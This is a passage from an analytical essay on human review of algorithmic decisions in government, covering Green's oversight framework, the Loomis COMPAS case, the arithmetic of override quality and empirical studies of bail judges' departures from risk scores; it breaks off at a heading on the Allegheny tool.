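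Herrmann's comparison with people is fair but limited. An official's written reasons may not be the real ones either, and the Texas magistrates seem to have followed rules they never stated. A court could deal with both problems by holding the agency to the reasons in its letter, whether a person or a program wrote them. But this works only if someone at the agency is prepared to defend those reasons, and Bavaria's bill did not require that.

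Other legislatures have taken different approaches. A draft law that the German state of Baden-Württemberg published for consultation would allow automated decisions only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment (Beteiligungsportal Baden-Württemberg, 2025). Austria's lower house voted to allow automated decisions on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). Until then, a person had to approve every formal decision. The new provision covers both coded rules and AI, and the responsible minister gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples, according to Cornelißen's *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). People have two weeks to ask for an official to look at a decision, according to Januschewsky's *KI-Bescheide in Österreich* (2026). Januschewsky, a consultant on AI compliance, supports the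 idea but thinks the law goes too far because citizens have to ask for human review.

### Green's institutional oversight

Sorting decisions only by type leaves out the quality of the software. A program that applies a simple rule may be badly written, and one that advises on a difficult question may be very good. Green therefore sorts decisions by both how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

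He would first ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police, on the ground that greater accuracy would not make them just. For the rest, the agency would consult a table with four combinations:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mainly or alone. The algorithm has a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
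| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone. | People decide, mainly or alone. The algorithm has a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit. |

Green calls an algorithm trustworthy, whether or not officials trust it, if tests for the particular task have shown it to be accurate and fair, the thing it predicts can be measured properly, and outsiders can examine its code, its data and how it was developed. More serious decisions require stronger evidence. Green treats both scales as continuous, so the four boxes mark extremes.

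A well-tested program that counts days would belong in the lower left box, where Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse. A model that advises officials on whether there was a good reason for a delay would belong on the right. Even if it did well in tests, officials would decide without it unless research showed that they made better decisions with it.

The agency would have to justify all this in writing. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could do so. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems and possible remedies, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Before relying on referees to catch a model's mistakes, Nevada would have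 had to show that a referee could do so in five minutes.

The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he proposes something like the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded. But the agency makes the final decision under that procedure, so the public has less power than it does through a council vote.

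### Who gets the blame

Green's second reason for moving oversight to the institution is that when policy relies on an official to catch an algorithm's errors, the official takes the blame for them, although agency leaders and suppliers chose the system. The leaders and suppliers can then praise the algorithm for good results and blame the official for bad ones.

His main example is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the first known arrest in the United States to result from a faulty facial recognition match. All three companies that supplied parts of the system blamed the officers for acting on the match without a proper investigation. The police chief later told *60 Minutes* that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

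The chief was right that the investigation was poor, but as Green points out, the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%. A tool that is right 4% of the time might still give detectives leads, but a department that uses it should expect some detectives to rely on it too much. Despite considerable opposition, department leaders had also chosen a technology known to do badly on Black faces for a city with a very large Black population. When Detroit settled the man's lawsuit in 2024, the police department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. That rule binds the institution, which could have adopted it before the arrest.

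Green would still hold front-line staff responsible in some cases, depending on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it. On that view, the Detroit officers would share responsibility with their chief, because checking where a suspect was on the day of a crime is ordinary police work. A benefits clerk who failed to find an error in the averaging formula would have a much better defence.

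### Cost, delay and the error that needs correcting today

Green's procedure would be expensive, but its cost would not grow with the number of cases. If an evaluation costs $300,000 and a human review costs $10, an agency that reviews 60,000 refusals a year spends $600,000 a year on reviews, twice the cost of the evaluation. For a county office with 1,500 refusals a year, the evaluation costs as much as 20 years of reviews. Small offices could share an evaluation, but Green notes that officials' responses to an algorithm depend on local details. Someone would also have to repeat part of the work whenever the supplier changed the model or the legislature changed the law.

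Delay matters because people are deciding cases in the meantime, and they may be as inconsistent as the Miami asylum judges. Asylum decisions need much discretion, so Green's default would leave them to the judges without requiring evidence that the judges decide well. He replies that an agency without an algorithm can still reform itself in other ways. That is true, but his procedure makes the agency justify adopting an algorithm and doesn't make it justify leaving things as they are.

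Public approval may also be a weak safeguard. Green admits that no one has solved the problem of getting people to take part in such decisions. People who are behind on their rent are unlikely to spend an evening at a hearing about benefit software, and the people who do attend may care more about fraud. The public's representatives can also approve what Green would reject. Detroit's city council renewed the contract for its facial recognition software in September 2020, three months after the wrongful arrest became public. But the council members made that choice publicly, so voters could hold them responsible for it.

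For the individual claimant, the most serious objection is that approval comes before any decision about her. If a city approves a program that is right 99% of the time, it will get about 100 of every 10,000 claims wrong. Each of those people needs someone who can correct the error in time to pay the rent. Green does not want to abolish human review, but he has little confidence in rights to request it. Sorting decisions by type leaves the same problem, because the program handles simple claims without anyone looking at them.

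So both proposals still need a way to appeal that is better than having two weeks to respond to a letter. Dedyaev says appeals are the only means of correction built into these systems, and argues that an effective appeal procedure makes the agency bear part of the cost of its mistakes. An appeal can also help people who never complained. If the woman gets her 300 a week because the formula should have left out her unpaid leave, the agency can search its records for everyone else whose average included such weeks and pay them too.

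## Why a policy that requires both has no agreed measure of success

Green would let an agency combine an algorithm with human review only if research showed that the combination improved decisions. He says that what counts as an improvement depends on the context, and mentions accuracy and fairness as common standards. So an agency would have to decide what it wanted from its reviewers before it could run the research. According to Green, existing policies are little help with this because they "lack a clear goal or measure of success".

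His argument starts from the conflict between the consistency that governments want from algorithms and the flexibility they want from people. A policy that demands both without ranking them leaves open how much of one to give up for the other, so any result can count as a success or a failure. If clerks often override a program, an inspector can praise their flexibility or criticise their inconsistency. If they rarely override it, the inspector can praise their consistency or accuse them of rubber-stamping.

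Green also accuses these policies of circular reasoning. His main example is the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the commercial risk score.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences as the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

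Before sentencing, the judge, Scott Horne, received a background report that included COMPAS scores. They rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the scores were factors in determining the sentence.

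At the hearing in August 2013, Horne spent most of his explanation on Loomis's long criminal record, his failures under earlier supervision, the danger to bystanders, and why he did not believe Loomis's account of the shooting. Near the end he added that COMPAS had identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. On both charges the prison term was longer than the state's corrections department had recommended, although the department's figures left out any increase for repeat offending.

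Loomis asked for a new sentence. His expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that a judge who used it ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was. Horne replied that the scores had only corroborated his findings, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. Loomis had argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score judged him by data about a group, and that it considered his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report. The court held that a score based on group data could contribute to an individual sentence as long as it was not the determinative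 factor. It also found that considering sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex in sentencing.

Bradley then limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain other factors that "independently support" the sentence. But they may consider a score as one relevant factor when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether community supervision would be safe, or set conditions such as drug testing.

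### Is the reasoning circular?

Green objects that a score can improve a judge's sentences only by changing some of them, so if it is not allowed to change any, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

Horne's decision fits this description. The court accepted his use of the score largely because it had made no difference. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, Wisconsin's lawyers likewise argued in *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) that a judge may consider a risk assessment as long as the judge does not base the sentence on it. Chief Justice Roggensack made a similar distinction in her concurring opinion in the Wisconsin case. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS by weighing it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it.

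However, a factor that a judge weighs with others can still change the sentence. A burglar's record and steady job might support either probation or a year in jail. A judge who is leaning slightly towards jail sees a low score and chooses probation. The score has changed the sentence, but the burglar's record and job would have justified probation without it. On this reading, a score may inform a sentence without determining it, and the rule is not circular.

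Bradley's list of permitted uses supports this reading. It allows judges to use scores to divert "prison-bound" offenders, which changes whether those offenders go to prison. That is hard to reconcile with her ban on using scores to determine whether someone goes to prison, unless "determine" means deciding on the score alone. She may instead have meant that judges can use scores only to reduce punishment, but she did not say so.

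The word "determinative" is the weak point, because the burglar would have gone to jail without the low score, so in one ordinary sense the score did determine his sentence. The court upheld the sentence Horne gave Loomis partly because Horne could say that the score had made no such difference. But the court decided only that Horne's use of the score was lawful, and did not rule that a judge in the burglar's case would have acted unlawfully. Green's charge fairly describes how the court dealt with Loomis's sentence, but it is too strong as a description of everything the court allowed.

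People can agree on what a policy did and still disagree about whether it worked. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That result should please someone who thinks scores should only corroborate what judges would do anyway, but disappoint a legislator who introduced them to keep low-risk people out of prison.

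The court also could not check Horne's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence. He may have been right, but Green points out that people often give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises without noticing. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* warned that judges might find the court's cautions hard to follow in practice. Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that lawyers on both sides had been unable to answer many of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and that the court had still refused a brief from the company that made it.

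### Three offices with the same program

Suppose three offices use the same program for yes-or-no decisions on benefit claims. Each office has 10,000 similar claims, and the program decides 9,000 of them correctly. The offices differ only in how their officials use the power to override it.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Overrides that were right | 150 | 600 | 0 |
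| Overrides that were wrong | 50 | 900 | 0 |
| Correct decisions after review | 9,100 (91%) | 8,700 (87%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Decisions that follow the program | 98% | 85% | 100% |
| Program's errors caught, out of 1,000 | 150 | 600 | 0 |

The offices rank A, C, B by accuracy and C, A, B by consistency, if consistency means following the shared program. A campaigner who thinks reviewers exist to catch the program's errors would rank them B, A, C.

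How often officials follow the program is only a rough measure of consistency, because some overrides may rightly treat different cases differently. But 1,500 overrides, most of them wrong, are unlikely to reflect careful distinctions between cases.

The aims conflict, but some comparisons are easy. Office A is more accurate and more consistent than Office B, so nobody who cares only about those two things should prefer B. Choosing between A and C is harder because A makes 100 more correct decisions but also departs from the program 200 more times.

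The gain or loss from overriding follows a simple formula. With yes-or-no decisions, overriding a wrong decision makes it right, and overriding a right decision makes it wrong. If officials override *n* decisions, and a share *q* of those overrides are right, the office gains *nq* correct decisions and loses *n*(1 − *q*). The net gain is:

*nq* − *n*(1 − *q*) = *n*(2*q* − 1)

For Office A, this is 200 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 100. For Office B, it is 1,500 × (2 × 0.4 − 1) = −300. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. The formula does not work for decisions about amounts, because an official can replace one wrong amount with another.

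In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) similarly divide the results of assisted decisions into how well things would have gone if someone had followed all the algorithm's recommendations, and the gain or loss from people's departures from them.

Office B's officials recognised the program's errors much better than chance, but their overrides still did harm. The program was wrong about 10% of claims, so overriding it at random would have been right 10% of the time. The officials' overrides were right 40% of the time. A better program makes their task harder. If it were right about 99% of claims, random overrides would be right only 1% of the time, but officials would still need to be right more than half the time. Green connects this kind of difficulty with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of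 automation" in 1983. An organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it.

### When one error is worse than another

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may see a wrongful refusal as worse than an undue payment. Suppose that every override in the three offices turned a refusal into a payment. Let *a* be the cost of a wrongful refusal and *b* the cost of an undue payment. The net benefit of the overrides is:

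*n*[*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*]

This is positive when *q* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If the two errors are equally bad, officials again have to be right more than half the time. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as the other error, they only have to be right more than a quarter of the time.

With that weighting, Office B does best. Its overrides prevent 600 wrongful refusals, which adds 1,800 units, and cause 900 undue payments, which subtracts 900, for a net gain of 900 units. Office A's net gain is 400. Office B does better than Office A once a wrongful refusal is about 1.9 times as bad as an undue payment.

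The same weighting has the opposite effect when officials override to stop payments. They would have to be right more than three-quarters of the time, because each mistake leaves someone without money they are owed. Office A would only break even, and Office B would do a lot of damage. So an agency can't set a target for the quality of overrides without considering their direction. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same kind of threshold in a hiring example, where a manager should hire only if the chance that the applicant is good exceeds a figure that depends on how serious each of the two possible mistakes is.

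### Why counting overrides does not help

Overrides are easy to count, which makes their number appealing as evidence of real review. According to Green, European and British data protection bodies warn in their guidance that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. The Wisconsin corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the assessment did not take into account.

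But the number of overrides doesn't measure whether they help. If two offices each override 500 decisions, and 80% of the overrides are right in one but only 20% in the other, the first ends up with 300 more correct decisions and the second with 300 fewer. An inspector who looked only at the number of overrides would think both offices were reviewing equally well.

Turning an expected override rate into a target could reduce accuracy. Suppose Office A's manager tells staff to reach the 10% rate. Staff have already overridden the 200 claims they felt sure about, so they choose another 800 almost at random. About 8.7% of the remaining decisions are wrong, so roughly 69 of the new overrides will be right and 731 wrong. Accuracy falls from 91% to about 84%.

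A complete absence of overrides is usually more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is a reasonable suspicion about Office C, where 1,000 errors went through. It would be unfair to a clerk who had checked only 50 claims from a program that is wrong on one claim in 1,000. A clerk may also read every file and be unable to spot the errors.

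Frequent overrides can also mean that the algorithm is bad. Green argues that if an agency expects its staff to correct an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. For these reasons, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could really change outcomes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. It adds that the number of complaints is a poor guide, because people may not know how to complain or may be afraid to.

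### Outcomes that nobody sees

Calculating *q* requires knowing which decisions were right. If a decision depends on the number of days between two dates, an auditor can check it by recounting them. But when a decision depends on a prediction, the decision often prevents anyone from learning whether the prediction was correct.

Court records cannot show whether judges improve on a program's bail decisions, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Suppose judges release 40 defendants whom the program would have jailed, and 30 of them return. By that measure, 75% of these overrides were right. The judges also jail 40 defendants whom the program would have released. If all of them would have returned, only 30 of the 80 overrides were right, and the judges made 20 more wrong decisions than the program would have. If none of them would have returned,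 70 of the 80 were right, and the judges made 60 fewer wrong decisions than the program would have.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions selected which outcomes appear in the data. Benefits agencies have a version of it, since they may investigate the people they pay but usually hear about a wrongful refusal only if the person appeals. Programmes that provide help have a related difficulty. If a job seeker gets extra training and then finds work, nobody can tell from that case alone whether she would have found it without the training.

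An experiment can avoid part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) sets out a method for trials that randomly vary whether the decision maker receives an algorithm's recommendation. Decisions made with and without the recommendation can then be compared, even though some outcomes are missing. As a simplified example, suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and judges see a risk score only for the second.

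| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and returned to court | 600 | 625 |
| Released and failed to return | 100 | 95 |

Let *R* be the number of people in each group who would fail to return if released. Nobody knows *R*, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in the two groups. Without the score, the judges released 100 people who failed to return and 600 who returned. They therefore jailed 400 − *R* of the 1,000 − *R* people who would have returned, which makes 500 − *R* errors in total. With the score, they released 95 people who failed to return and jailed 375 − *R* who would have returned, which makes 470 − *R* errors. The difference between the totals doesn't depend on *R*, so the score prevented about 30 errors.

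Comparing decisions made with and without the risk score shows how much the score helped the judges, but not how many errors they still made. Comparing the judges with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm might release people whom the judges jailed in both groups, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. In Ben-Michael's trial of a pretrial risk assessment, the recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a language model available at the time, would have made the decisions less accurate.

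Even complete records of what people did after release would leave out much of what courts care about. Bradley noted that sentencing has four commonly accepted purposes: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. COMPAS was designed to identify an offender's needs and risk of reoffending. A judge might reasonably give a low-risk offender a long sentence for a terrible crime, and the offender's later good behaviour would not prove the judge wrong.

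### Measures that an agency could use

An agency still has to evaluate its reviewers. One way is to compare the joint decisions of officials and the program against those each would have made alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people may take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it to do better than either could alone.

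Whether the policy counts as a success can depend on which of these standards is used. Suppose Office B's officials would get 80% of claims right without the program. Their 87% with it is better than they could do alone but worse than the program's 90%. Office B also catches more errors than the other offices, so it looks successful if the errors it adds aren't counted. It fails the third and most demanding standard, as many such combinations do. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that measured people, algorithms and the two together, in which the combination did best in only 16.

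The right comparison depends partly on what the agency could lawfully do instead. If a statute requires an official to make the final decision, the agency can't let the program decide alone, so it should ask whether officials do better with the program than without it. If the agency could automate the decision, it should ask whether officials using the program do better than the 90% the program achieves alone.

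A second measure is the quality of overrides, or *q*. It is useful, but it rewards officials for overriding too rarely. An official who corrects one glaring error a year and lets the rest through has a perfect score. The agency therefore also needs to know what share of the program's errors officials caught. Office A scores 75% on override quality and caught 15% of errors, while Office B scores 40% and caught 60%.

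Agencies can test their reviewers more directly with planted errors, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends for software. A benefits agency could mix old files with known correct answers into the ordinary work and attach wrong recommendations to some of them. It would have to count false alarms as well as errors caught, or Office B would again look best. The same paper suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The agency could then compare the reviewer's first answer, the program's answer and the final decision in every case. But the program will save little time if reviewers have to decide each claim before seeing its recommendation.

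All these measures need a right answer, and a test such as "good reason for delay" does not supply one. A similar difficulty arose in *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI used in public services. Its experiment counted an output as correct if it matched a label that people had given to the same item, but those labels were judgements that could be wrong.

An agency could instead measure how often its reviewers agree, by giving the same files to two of them separately. The agency would not need to know the right decisions, but the reviewers in Office C would agree perfectly because they never override anything. Even two reviewers who each override 2% of claims at random would agree about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²), because both leave most claims alone. A more informative measure is how often one reviewer overrides the claims that the other overrides. If they override at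 random, the rate would be 2%. If it is 70%, the reviewers are at least responding to the same things in the files, although they may share a prejudice.

Random audits give the best overall picture, provided that auditors decide each case before seeing the program's answer or the official's. The sample has to include claims that nobody questioned. A simple random sample of 400 claims from Office A would contain only about eight overrides, too few to judge their quality. Auditors could instead check all 200 overrides and a random 400 of the 9,800 decisions that followed the program. They would expect to find about 35 errors among the 400, which would put the total number of errors that officials missed at about 850, give or take 270.

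In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a good reason to pay for audits. It would also mean that deference could depend on the choice of standards, since an agency could pass an audit of overall accuracy and fail one that gave more weight to wrongful refusals.

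### Saving an override for a better case

So far, we have treated each override as a separate choice. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) study officials who can make only a limited number of overrides. The limit may come from a shortage of housing places, managers who dislike exceptions, or a lack of time. An official who makes one exception may therefore be unable to make another later.

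In the model, two households compete for one place in each period. The default policy gives the place to the household in greater need. The caseworker can override the policy and give the place to the other household if that household would benefit more. The caseworker has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods and wants to maximize the total benefit.

The best strategy is a threshold rule. The caseworker should use an override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping it for later. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the most that a caseworker can expect to gain with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. With *t* periods left, including the present one, the threshold is:

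*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

Suppose a caseworker has one override and two days left to use it. Each day, there is an even chance that the household in greater need would also benefit more, in which case an override would gain nothing. Otherwise, an override would gain either 2 or 10 months of stable housing, with each equally likely. Keeping the override for the last day gains 3 months on average (½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10). The caseworker should therefore use it on the first day for a gain of 10 months but not for a gain of 2. This strategy gains 4.75 months on average, compared with 4.5 for using the override at the first opportunity.

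The caseworker was right to wait, but an auditor who looked only at the first day's file might mark the caseworker down for passing over a household that would have gained two more months than the one that got the place.

The model gives another reason not to judge officials by how often they override. If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and the caseworker would behave in the same way. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the override rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. In the example, suppose the possible gains are 5 and 7 months instead of 2 and 10. The average is unchanged and the threshold is still 3, but the caseworker should now accept either gain on the first day. The chance of an override that day rises from 25% to 50%, although the caseworker is no better or worse at the job. When a few cases matter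 much more than the rest, good officials will save their overrides for those cases.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used professional judgement, not a formula, to place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers therefore had to infer a default policy by fitting a short decision tree to the placements, and they counted any departure from the tree as an override. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the tree predicted transitional housing. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

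This is consistent with caseworkers managing a limited supply of exceptions, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the calendar pattern. For example, a household that has waited all weekend may be in worse shape by Monday. The records also do not show how much anyone gained from an override, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the caseworkers used their discretion well.

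The model has a best strategy because success in the model means the largest total benefit. The default policy is meant instead to help the people in greatest need. By that standard, every override in the model gives the place to the wrong household. A legislature that wanted both would still have to decide how much extra benefit justifies passing over someone in greater need.

### Who may set the weights

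The obvious reply to Green is that he has described a trade-off, not a contradiction. Governments pursue conflicting aims all the time. A lower speed limit saves lives and makes journeys longer, yet people can compare two speed limits once they have decided how much delay is acceptable. Oversight can work in the same way. If each override turned a refusal into a payment, three ways of weighing the results of the three offices would each put a different office first:

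| How the results count | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error costs 1 | **100** | −300 | 0 |
| A wrongful refusal costs 3 and an undue payment costs 1 | 400 | **900** | 0 |
| Every error costs 1, and every departure from the program costs 0.6 | −20 | −1,200 | **0** |

Other writers also treat this as a choice for policymakers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe the roles a person might play in an automated process and want regulators to choose among them deliberately. Gaube and colleagues allow for a primary and a secondary goal, such as safety first and efficiency second. A benefits law could specify, for example, that reviewers are there to reduce wrongful refusals and that two reviewers should normally reach the same result on the same file.

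This reply refutes the claim that requiring both is illogical. It does much less to defend existing policies, since most of them do not set the weights. Green says that combining people and algorithms well requires deciding on the proper role of rules and discretion in light of the trade-offs. He objects that legislators ask for both without making that decision.

If a policy doesn't say how to weigh wrongful refusals against undue payments, the officials will decide for themselves. Suppose two clerks both think that a claim the program recommends refusing has a 40% chance of being valid. One believes that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an undue payment, so she pays any claim with more than a 25% chance. The other thinks the two errors are equally bad and pays only above 50%. The first clerk would pay this claim and the second would refuse it, even though they agree about the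 facts. Leaving the weights open can therefore produce the inconsistency that the agency bought the program to remove. The program's supplier may also set the weights without telling anyone, when it chooses the score at which the program recommends refusal.

A legislature has the best claim to decide, because the choice is about how to divide the harm of mistakes between claimants and taxpayers. It already does something similar when it sets a standard of proof. Magistrates in Harris County may demand money from a misdemeanour defendant only on clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee. If that means at least 75% sure, the law in effect treats a wrongful demand for money as three times as bad as a wrongful release. Legislators are unlikely to write such numbers into a benefits statute, but they could say which error is worse and by roughly how much. The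 agency could then choose and publish the figures, so that claimants and courts could challenge them.

Some protections should not be weighed against other benefits. Loomis argued that the constitution entitled him to an individual sentence based on accurate information. If he was right, more accurate sentences for other defendants would not have made up for violating his rights. A legislature can treat such protections as minimum conditions. For example, it can require that every claimant who is refused gets reasons and a chance to reply, even if average results get worse. The weights are then used only to compare policies that meet those conditions.

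Whoever sets the weights should do so before the results come in, because afterwards the manager of each of the three offices could pick the row of the table in which that office comes first.

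## Whether officials' departures from algorithms improve decisions

In the previous section's imaginary Office B, officials recognised the program's errors better than chance, but their overrides still did harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the overrides of real bail judges and found that most judges did no better than chance.

### Bail judges and the risk score

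The judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Before each decision they received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, for the defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest. The report also included a recommendation based on the scores, along with some facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charges. Between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

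The law there allows bail judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends, which Angelova and colleagues call misconduct. This makes success easier to define than in most public decisions. But a judge could achieve a low misconduct rate by jailing nearly everyone, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers, but ranks defendants' risk in the same order as the algorithm, would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

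Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. To estimate how often they would have committed misconduct, the researchers relied on the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 11%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see about 12%, which is also the algorithm's misconduct rate at that cutoff. This method extends a trend beyond the data, but other ways of extending it gave similar results. If the researchers had instead assumed only the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm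 could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. These figures compare the algorithm alone with judges who saw its scores, and those judges might have done even worse without them.

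The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so an inspector could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides. The groups also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The researchers built a second algorithm to find out what the judges were adding. It imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first algorithm. The better judges did better than the imitation of them, which suggests that they had learned something useful from the rest of the report or from the hearing. The other judges did worse than the imitation of them, so what they added was mostly noise.

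Some of that noise had identifiable causes. The weaker judges released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, while the better judges showed no such reaction. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

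A judge who jailed fewer people out of concern for their children would look unskilled by this measure. The criticism is limited here because the law forbids bail judges to pursue other aims, and because the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. It would apply more strongly to most other public decisions, including sentencing.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

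The judges in that city received a score and a recommendation together. Albright (2025) separated the two in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* by studying Kentucky, where bail judges already had access to a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy kept the predictions and added a recommendation against requiring money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk.

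Decisions not to demand money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, even though the recommendation followed automatically from a risk level judges could already see and so gave them little new information. Part of the rise occurred because the policy also directed judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the risk level would have given judges hardly any new information.

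Albright suggests that the recommendation changed how much blame judges expected. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. Green worried that officials would take the blame for an algorithm's errors. Both can be true, because officials risk more blame when they depart from a recommendation than when they follow it. Agreement with an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that an official believes it is right.

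Albright measured how the recommendations changed decisions, not whether the new decisions were better. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), Albright's earlier work on the same reform found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

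Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the effects of giving Virginia judges risk scores for felony sentencing. As Lee and colleagues summarise the results, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but public safety did not improve as the tool's designers had expected. Judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

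Leniency towards the young is an error if the aim is to prevent crime, because young people reoffend more. But a sentencing judge may also think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same offence. Stevenson and Doleac's finding therefore does not show whether judges predicted badly or pursued another lawful aim. Conflicting aims cannot fully explain disappointing overrides, however, because most judges in the later bail study did badly even though the law gave them only one aim.

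### How the Allegheny tool works

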